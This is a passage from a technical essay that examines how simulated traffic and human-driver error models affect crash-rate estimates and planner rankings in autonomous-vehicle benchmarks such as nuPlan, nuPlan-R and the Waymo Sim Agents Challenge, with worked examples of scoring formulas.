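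An earlier Michigan test, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, had used hand-written rules for such interventions. Feng and colleagues instead trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for making the weighted crash estimate less variable. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because crashes were too rare in the training data, so Feng and colleagues discarded every step at which the background cars' choices could hardly affect the chance of a crash. This removed more than 99.7% of the steps on a two-lane motorway. The word "dense" refers to the concentrated information in the remaining data.

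On that motorway, a simulated automated vehicle crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million runs of 400 m in normal traffic. With the trained adversaries it crashed 3.2 times per 1,000 runs, so those crashes had an average weight of about 1/20,000. The method needed 91,000 runs, compared with 190 million for ordinary simulation, which made it about 2,100 times faster. Across seven motorway settings, the speed-up ranged from 940 to 2,300 times.

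Feng and colleagues also drove a real car, running the open-source driving system Autoware, among virtual traffic on two test tracks. They needed 156 laps on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million without the method. These speed-ups, both over 100,000-fold, are the largest in the paper, but they come from its least realistic traffic. To make the track tests practical, they had replaced the models built from recordings with randomised versions of the IDM and MOBIL.

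They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates equal, on average, the result of ordinary simulation in the same traffic. Recordings contain very few of the extreme events that determine a crash rate, so taking the traffic entirely from recorded driving doesn't establish, as they argue it does, that the traffic can represent real-world safety. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) likewise defines the crash rate as an average over the modelled driving, so that rate also depends on the human-driver model.

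In Feng and colleagues' simulations, no background car can brake harder than 4 m/s². Suppose an automated vehicle follows 20 m behind its leader, with both travelling at 25 m/s, and takes one second to respond before braking at 8 m/s². If the leader brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 16 m. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², both vehicles have the same braking distance, but the automated vehicle travels 25 m before it starts braking, so it crashes. The simulations would never produce this crash, because p(x) is zero for such braking.

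### Adding human error

The group's more recent work represents mistakes directly. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator in which a tester can define a dangerous behaviour by its trigger, the resulting action and its probability. A possible trigger for a rear-end crash is a car less than 20 m ahead that is travelling at least 5 m/s slower. The tester can then adjust the probabilities to match crash records.

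*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent safety test that uses this approach. Its lead author, Henry Liu, also worked on NeuralNDE and dense reinforcement learning. At every step, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This is much closer to real inattention than white noise or CARL's random accelerations, because the driver fails to respond to one vehicle but otherwise drives normally.

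To set the probabilities, Liu and colleagues estimate how much each kind of error contributes to each type of crash. They multiply each error's probability by a factor between 0.5 and 2, chosen to bring the simulated crash types closer to the records, then rerun the simulation and repeat. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports a simulated human crash rate of 2.93 per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan records. As with NeuralNDE, the close match mainly shows that the tuning worked. The paper also reports the simulated distributions of speed, traffic density and waiting time at lights, but the team had no real-world data to compare them with.

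The team tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the university's urban test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, or 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Its true crash rate could be even higher, because the software received the exact positions of other vehicles and so could not make sensing errors. Even if an error in the human-driver model caused ten times too many crashes, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as a person. But for a vehicle that drives about as well as people do, the same error would determine whether the test rated it better or worse than a human driver.

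The estimate of 21 million ordinary laps from the 2023 track test at Mcity implies a crash rate for Autoware of roughly 1.4 per million laps, on the order of a thousand times lower than the 2026 rate. The software, route and traffic all changed between the two, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the simulated drivers.

Some of the 2026 findings hold even if the human-driver model's probabilities are wrong. When another car slightly encroached on Autoware's path at a roundabout entrance, the software replanned its route and sometimes got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. The fault was real however often drivers encroach like this. The probabilities matter when a tester estimates how often a failure will happen.

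### What data could validate the extremes

A model can match the human crash rate and still predict the wrong crash rate for an automated vehicle. Suppose that in one model, 1 in 1,000 drivers fails to respond for 2.5 s after the leader brakes, and that a second model adds another 3 in 1,000 who fail to respond for 1.5 s. If human leaders usually brake gently enough that only the longer lapse ends in a crash, both models produce the same human crash rate. In the earlier case, an automated vehicle brakes from 20 m/s for a shadow, with a follower 24.6 m behind. Any lapse longer than 1.23 s then causes a collision, so the second model predicts four times as many collisions as the first.

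Near misses provide more data than crashes, but they don't establish which distribution is correct either. If the standard deviation of the normal distribution in the first example rises from 0.5 to 0.685 m/s², its drivers brake harder than 2 m/s² as often as those in the Laplace model, about 0.17% of the time. The Laplace drivers still brake harder than 3 m/s² 17 times as often, and harder than 4 m/s² over 2,000 times as often. A tester who matched only the number of events beyond 2 m/s² would miss these differences. Checking several thresholds would help, as long as the recordings contain enough events at each one.

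Crashes and near misses can also have different causes. A near miss usually means that someone noticed the danger in time, so near misses overrepresent attentive drivers. A model could reproduce near misses well without including any drivers who never notice the danger.

Police reports cover enough driving to measure how often crashes happen, but they rarely give the gap and speeds in the last few seconds before a crash. They also omit many minor collisions, whereas NeuralNDE counts any overlap between two vehicles as a crash. Roadside sensors like those in Ann Arbor record the movements before a crash, but only at one site, and they can't show where the driver was looking.

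Recordings from cars fitted with cameras and radar can show how long drivers look away and how late they brake, which a model of human error needs to include. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) uses data from the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving around Washington, D.C., for two years with radar and five video channels per car. The study counted any collision as a crash, and any conflict that required a sudden, severe evasive manoeuvre as a near-crash. Such recordings contain few serious crashes. At one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles, collecting the 96 crashes needed to estimate a rate to within 20% would take about 51 million miles of driving.

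Robotaxi fleets could provide evidence that these sources lack, because the vehicles record how people drive behind them, including when they brake unexpectedly. A tester could fit the length and frequency of lapses to in-car video, hold those values fixed, and then predict how often people run into the back of robotaxis, and at what speed. If the prediction held in a city that had supplied none of the data, it would be much stronger evidence than a simulated crash rate tuned to match the real one.

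## Replacing rule-based traffic in the nuPlan benchmark

Besides estimating a single automated vehicle's crash rate, researchers use simulation to compare planners, the programs that choose a vehicle's path and speed. In these comparisons, the ranking usually matters most. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for comparing planners, from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, none of it at night or in heavy rain (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024).

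Every test starts from a recorded scene. The planner takes over the car that made the recording and drives it for 15 seconds. The simulator tells it where the other road users are, so the test leaves out mistakes in sensing. The planner's score for the scene is

$$M \times \frac{5\,(\text{TTC}) + 5\,(\text{progress}) + 4\,(\text{speed limit}) + 2\,(\text{comfort})}{16},$$

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The factor M is normally 1 but drops to 0 if the planner causes a collision with another vehicle, leaves the drivable area or hardly moves. A planner that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores 15/16, or 0.94. Published tables usually give the average over all scenes, multiplied by 100.

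### Replayed cars and IDM cars

nuPlan offers two kinds of surrounding traffic. In the first, every vehicle replays its recording. A replayed car can't brake for the automated vehicle, but it can also be too helpful. Suppose the recorded driver changed lanes and the car behind slowed down to make room. The replayed car slows down at the same moment whatever the planner does, so a planner that pushes in without looking gets its gap. One that sensibly waits two seconds may find the gap closing. Replay therefore favours planners that do what the recorded driver did, when the recorded driver did it.

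In the second kind, the vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the centre of their lane under the IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists still move as recorded. IDM cars respond only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that these cars ignore a neighbour trying to change lanes, then brake too hard when it moves in.

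Five planners recur in the comparisons below:

- PDM-Closed is rule-based. It generates several IDM-style plans along the lane, simulates each and picks the best.
- PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed.
- PlanTF is a neural network that imitates recorded drivers.
- Diffusion Planner, which Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, developed, also imitates recorded drivers. It generates its own path together with forecasts for its neighbours.
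- The CaRL planner learned by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. It has nothing to do with CARL, Poudel and colleagues' human-driver model.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for all of these except PDM-Hybrid in both kinds of traffic on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes.

| Driver | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 |
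| CaRL planner | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PlanTF | 84.6 | 76.1 |

Nearly all of the drop in the human's score in IDM traffic comes from collisions. These don't indicate bad driving, because the human's trajectory is replayed and can't respond to the IDM cars, which soon end up in places where the real cars never were. The imitation-based planners can respond to them, and PlanTF even did slightly better on collisions in IDM traffic. However, it made less progress, and its route completion fell from 90.7 to 77.2.

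Of the two planners that barely changed, PDM-Closed uses the IDM itself, and CaRL was trained among IDM cars, according to Hagedorn and colleagues. Karnchanachari and colleagues had warned that a planner based on the IDM may have an unfair advantage when the surrounding cars follow it too.

### Generating traffic by removing noise

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars with vehicles controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by removing noise. To train such a network, a program takes a recorded value x₀, such as a car's position one second later on some suitable scale, and mixes in random noise ε from a standard normal distribution. A common formula is

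$$x = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\;x_0 + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

If x₀ is 0.5, σ is 0.6 and the noise ε is 1, then x is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1. The network receives x, the noise level σ and the map, and must predict ε. If it correctly predicts 1, the program can recover the original value x₀ as (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. To generate new traffic, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

The diffusion model is trained to minimise the squared error of its noise predictions. In behavioural cloning, minimising squared error makes a model learn an average of human behaviour and lose the variety in how people drive. A diffusion model keeps much of that variety because each run starts from different noise. At a junction, for example, a simulated car may give way in one run and go first in another.

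An ordinary diffusion model generates the whole future at once, so its vehicles can't respond to anything that happens partway through. nuPlan-R therefore follows the Nexus design from *Decoupled Diffusion Sparks Adaptive Scene Generation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which gives every vehicle a separate noise level at every moment. Past movements and goals have little noise and guide the generation of future movements, which start out very noisy. When the automated vehicle moves, the program enters its actual position as a low-noise value, and the other vehicles' futures adjust to that position as the program removes their remaining noise.

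### Which vehicles react

Only some of the vehicles in nuPlan-R use this model. The program gives each vehicle i an interaction score

$$I_i = w_d\,e^{-d_i/d_0} + w_v\,\frac{|v_i|}{\max|v|} + w_h\,(1-|\cos\theta_i|),$$

where d is its distance from the automated vehicle, v its relative speed and θ the difference in direction. The k vehicles with the highest scores react, and all the others replay their recordings. Peng and colleagues say this saves computing time and keeps the traffic from drifting away from real driving. They don't report k, the weights w or the distance scale d₀.

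The formula may rank the car behind the automated vehicle too low. With both weights set to 1 and a distance scale of 20 m, a car following 10 m behind at the same speed scores 0.61, all from the distance term. An oncoming car 60 m away with the highest relative speed in the scene scores 1.05, even if it is on the far side of the road. With enough such cars in the scene, the follower replays its recording and will drive through the automated vehicle if the latter brakes for a shadow. The follower's score would rise as it closed in, but that helps only if the program keeps updating its choice of vehicles during the run.

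### How closely the traffic matches the recordings

Peng and colleagues ran eight-second simulations on Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes, and compared the two kinds of simulated traffic with the recordings. Diffusion Planner controlled the automated vehicle.

| Measure | Recordings | IDM | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from recorded TTC distribution (hundredths) | – | 6.15 | 1.49 |
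| Diversity of paths | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 4.36% | 0% | 4.79% |
| Collisions between other vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
| Collisions with the automated vehicle | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

IDM cars never leave the road because they follow lane centres. Real drivers sometimes cross the edge of the mapped road, presumably to park or turn into a driveway, so an off-road rate near 4% is more realistic than zero. The recorded collisions probably result mostly from errors in the estimated outlines of vehicles. If so, matching their rate does not make a model more realistic.

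On these measures, the diffusion traffic is clearly closer to recorded traffic than the IDM traffic is. Replaying some of the vehicles might automatically produce a close match, but it can't explain most of the improvement, because Nexus already reduced the TTC distance to 1.80 without Peng and colleagues' selection rule and extra smoothing.

The TTC measure says little about the most dangerous moments, however. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the share of readings in each TTC band in the recordings (p) and in the simulation (q) with the average of the two (m):

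$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

If TTC is below one second in 1 of every 1,000 recorded readings but never in the simulation, and the two distributions otherwise match, the divergence is about 0.035 hundredths. A model could therefore reproduce none of these near misses and still score far better than 1.49.

### Planner scores in diffusion traffic

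The next table gives Peng and colleagues' planner scores for randomly chosen scenes (Test14-random) and for the difficult ones.

| Driver | Random, IDM | Random, nuPlan-R | Hard, IDM | Hard, nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| *Rule-based* | | | | |
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| *Hybrid* | | | | |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
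| *Learned* | | | | |
| GC-PGP | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| UrbanDriver | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| RasterModel | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

The rule-based and hybrid planners all lost points. Four of the five learned planners gained points, and RasterModel lost a few. The order of the planners stayed the same on the random scenes. On the hard scenes, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF moved from third and fifth place to first and second, overtaking both versions of PDM. Peng and colleagues conclude that nuPlan-R is the fairer test and that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic.

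They also introduced a pass rate, the share of scenes in which a planner scores above 0.5 on every core measure. On the hard scenes it was 67% for PlanTF and 47% for PDM-Closed, a wider gap than in the main scores. They don't give pass rates in IDM traffic, so the gap may be unrelated to the change of traffic.

### A second learned traffic model disagrees

Hagedorn and colleagues had put a different learned model, SMART, into nuPlan a month earlier. SMART predicts each vehicle's next movement from a vocabulary of 1,024 half-second movements, much as a language model predicts the next word. All the vehicles react. Hagedorn and colleagues trained SMART on nuPlan recordings and made it always choose the most probable movement, which removes the rarer reactions it had learned.

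On Val14, 12 of the 13 planners lost between 2 and 8 points when SMART replaced the IDM, and the IDM planner's score stayed the same. Planners trained by imitation lost the most, about 5 points on average, whereas most learned planners had gained points in nuPlan-R. CaRL scored highest, at 90, followed by the two versions of PDM at 89. The order of the planners hardly changed on this set, although Hagedorn and colleagues say that IDM traffic distorts planner rankings.

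In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested many of the same planners in replayed, IDM and SMART traffic. Their scores on Test14-hard can be compared with those from nuPlan-R.

| Planner | IDM | SMART | Replay | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 74.0 | 65.1 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 | 72.2 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69.2 | 63.1 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
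| PlanTF | 61.6 | 57.5 | 69.7 | 73.4 |
| GC-PGP | 39.4 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 46.1 |

nuPlan-R puts these five planners in the same order as plain replay, and each score is within four points of the replay score. SMART keeps nearly the same order as the IDM. So the new ranking in nuPlan-R did not need reactive traffic at all, since replaying the recordings already produces it.

The replayed human's scores fit this reading. The replayed human can't react to traffic but scored 94 in nuPlan-R on the random scenes, so the vehicles nearby must have stayed close to their recorded paths. In SMART traffic it scored only 76 on Val14, lower than in IDM traffic. This is odd because Hagedorn and colleagues report that SMART's vehicles stray from their recorded positions by 0.75 m on average and the IDM's by 9.6 m. One possible explanation is that IDM vehicles reliably brake for whatever is in front of them,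 including the replayed human.

### Is the new ranking truer?

Test14-hard is biased against PDM-Closed because of how its scenes were selected. PDM-Closed was run on 100 scenes of each type, and the 20 in which it scored worst were kept. Suppose two equally good planners each fail, independently, in a random tenth of all scenes. In a test made up only of scenes in which the first planner failed, the first fails in every scene and the second in about a tenth of them.

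This handicap is largest in the kind of traffic used for the selection, which was probably replay. PDM-Closed scores 10 points lower in replay than in IDM traffic on the hard scenes, but less than 2 points lower on the random ones. If nuPlan-R's traffic is close to replay, PDM-Closed keeps most of the handicap there, which may be why the rankings changed only on the hard scenes.

Selection can't explain why PlanTF and Diffusion Planner also gained 5 or 6 points on the random scenes. Both had learned from recordings, and nuPlan-R gives them traffic that resembles those recordings. Diffusion Planner is also similar in design to the traffic model. Both are diffusion models with the same kind of network, and Peng and colleagues used a version of Diffusion Planner as a rival traffic model. But PlanTF, which is not a diffusion model, gained about twice as much as Diffusion Planner on the hard scenes,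 so the shared data probably matters more than the shared design.

Being tested in familiar traffic may have helped these planners, as calm traffic may have helped Wu's controller. Researchers could measure how much familiarity affects a ranking by training one planner separately in replayed, IDM and SMART traffic, then testing each version in all three. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training the CaRL planner among SMART vehicles, which would be a first step.

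Distelzweig and colleagues compared two planners on 30 lane-change scenes and found that which one scored higher depended on the traffic model. SPDM is a rule-based planner that assumes other cars will hold their speed. Their own planner, BIBeR, starts from SPDM's candidate paths but chooses among them by predicting how other drivers would respond. SPDM scored higher in IDM traffic (84.1 to 81.2), while BIBeR scored higher in SMART traffic (70.0 to 63.4). A developer would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two tests about whether reasoning about other drivers is worthwhile.

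With only 30 scenes, two that change from complete failure to a perfect score are enough to produce BIBeR's lead. BIBeR also relies on a neural network's forecasts of human behaviour, which suit SMART vehicles better than IDM cars. It would therefore gain from the switch even if SMART drives like the forecasting network and not like a person. Distelzweig and colleagues had also built a second version for IDM traffic, which first discards any path that looks bad if other cars hold their speed. Adapting the planner to the simulated drivers in this way raised BIBeR's score on the hard scenes from 79.6 to 83.0.

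None of these papers compares its ranking with results on real roads, so closer agreement with the recordings can't show which planner is safer, though it is a good reason to prefer learned traffic in ordinary situations. Researchers had not settled on one kind of traffic by late 2026. Two papers from that year each favour the kind in which their own planner did better. *Temporally Decoupled Diffusion Planning for Autonomous Driving* calls replay scores more indicative of a planner's intrinsic quality, while *ExecDiffuser* describes gains in reactive traffic as particularly relevant.

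### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

Hagedorn and colleagues chose SMART partly for its results in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which ranks traffic models rather than planners. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Each entry receives one second of recorded movement and generates 32 eight-second continuations of the scene (*UniMM*, 2025).

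The scoring program estimates a probability distribution from the 32 runs and looks up how likely it makes the recorded behaviour. If a car's recorded speed falls in a band that 8 of the 32 runs also reached, its likelihood is roughly 0.25. The program averages the logarithms over time and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \hat p_t(x_t)\right).$$

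This score handles variety better than the error of the best of 15 attempts. Suppose half of real drivers go first at a junction and half wait. A model with the right split averages 0.5, while one in which 90% go first averages √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A model also loses points if it spreads its drivers over places where real drivers never go. Even a perfect model scores below 1 whenever people are unpredictable, so the score doesn't measure how far a model is from perfect.

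The program repeats this for kinematic measures (speed, acceleration and turning), interactive measures (distance to the nearest object, collisions and TTC) and map measures (road edges and leaving the road). In 2025 Waymo added a measure for running red lights, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). Because the rules change every year, scores from different years are not directly comparable.

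*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that, under the 2025 rules, a model that keeps every agent at constant velocity scored 0.399, the older learned model TrafficBots 0.699 and the paper's own model 0.715. Most of the leading models predict movements from a fixed vocabulary, as SMART does, or train in closed loop. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.755 for a small SMART model trained in closed loop.

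The group scores published for the constant-velocity model and TrafficBots fit weights of 20% for kinematics, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map. For constant velocity, for example,

$$0.2\times0.225 + 0.45\times0.433 + 0.35\times0.454 = 0.399.$$

The same weights reproduce the 2024 scores, 0.76 for SMART and 0.62 for the IDM, that Hagedorn and colleagues quote as evidence that SMART is more realistic. About three quarters of SMART's lead comes from the map group. Both models score 0.48 on kinematics, so the challenge scores are not evidence that SMART's speeds and accelerations are more human than the IDM's.

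A model can score fairly well overall even when its speeds are unrealistic. *Human-like autonomy* describes drivers that learned by trial and error among copies of themselves, without imitating people. They scored 0.68 overall but only 0.22 on kinematics, about the same as a constant-velocity model. The small SMART model had the highest realism score in that comparison, but it collided more often and completed fewer trips than the drivers trained mainly among copies of themselves.

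Rare reactions barely affect the result. If one driver in 1,000 fails to brake in some situation, a perfect model has only a 3% chance of showing this in any of its 32 runs, so a model that leaves such drivers out does almost as well. Eight seconds is also too short to reveal lasting differences between drivers.

Montali and colleagues say that simulated drivers must be able to respond to whatever an automated vehicle does. The score can't test this directly, because entrants also simulate the automated vehicle, as *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the first year's winning entry, explains, and the scoring program compares the whole simulation with a recording in which that vehicle drove normally. A model could therefore rank first without ever encountering a planner that brakes for no reason.
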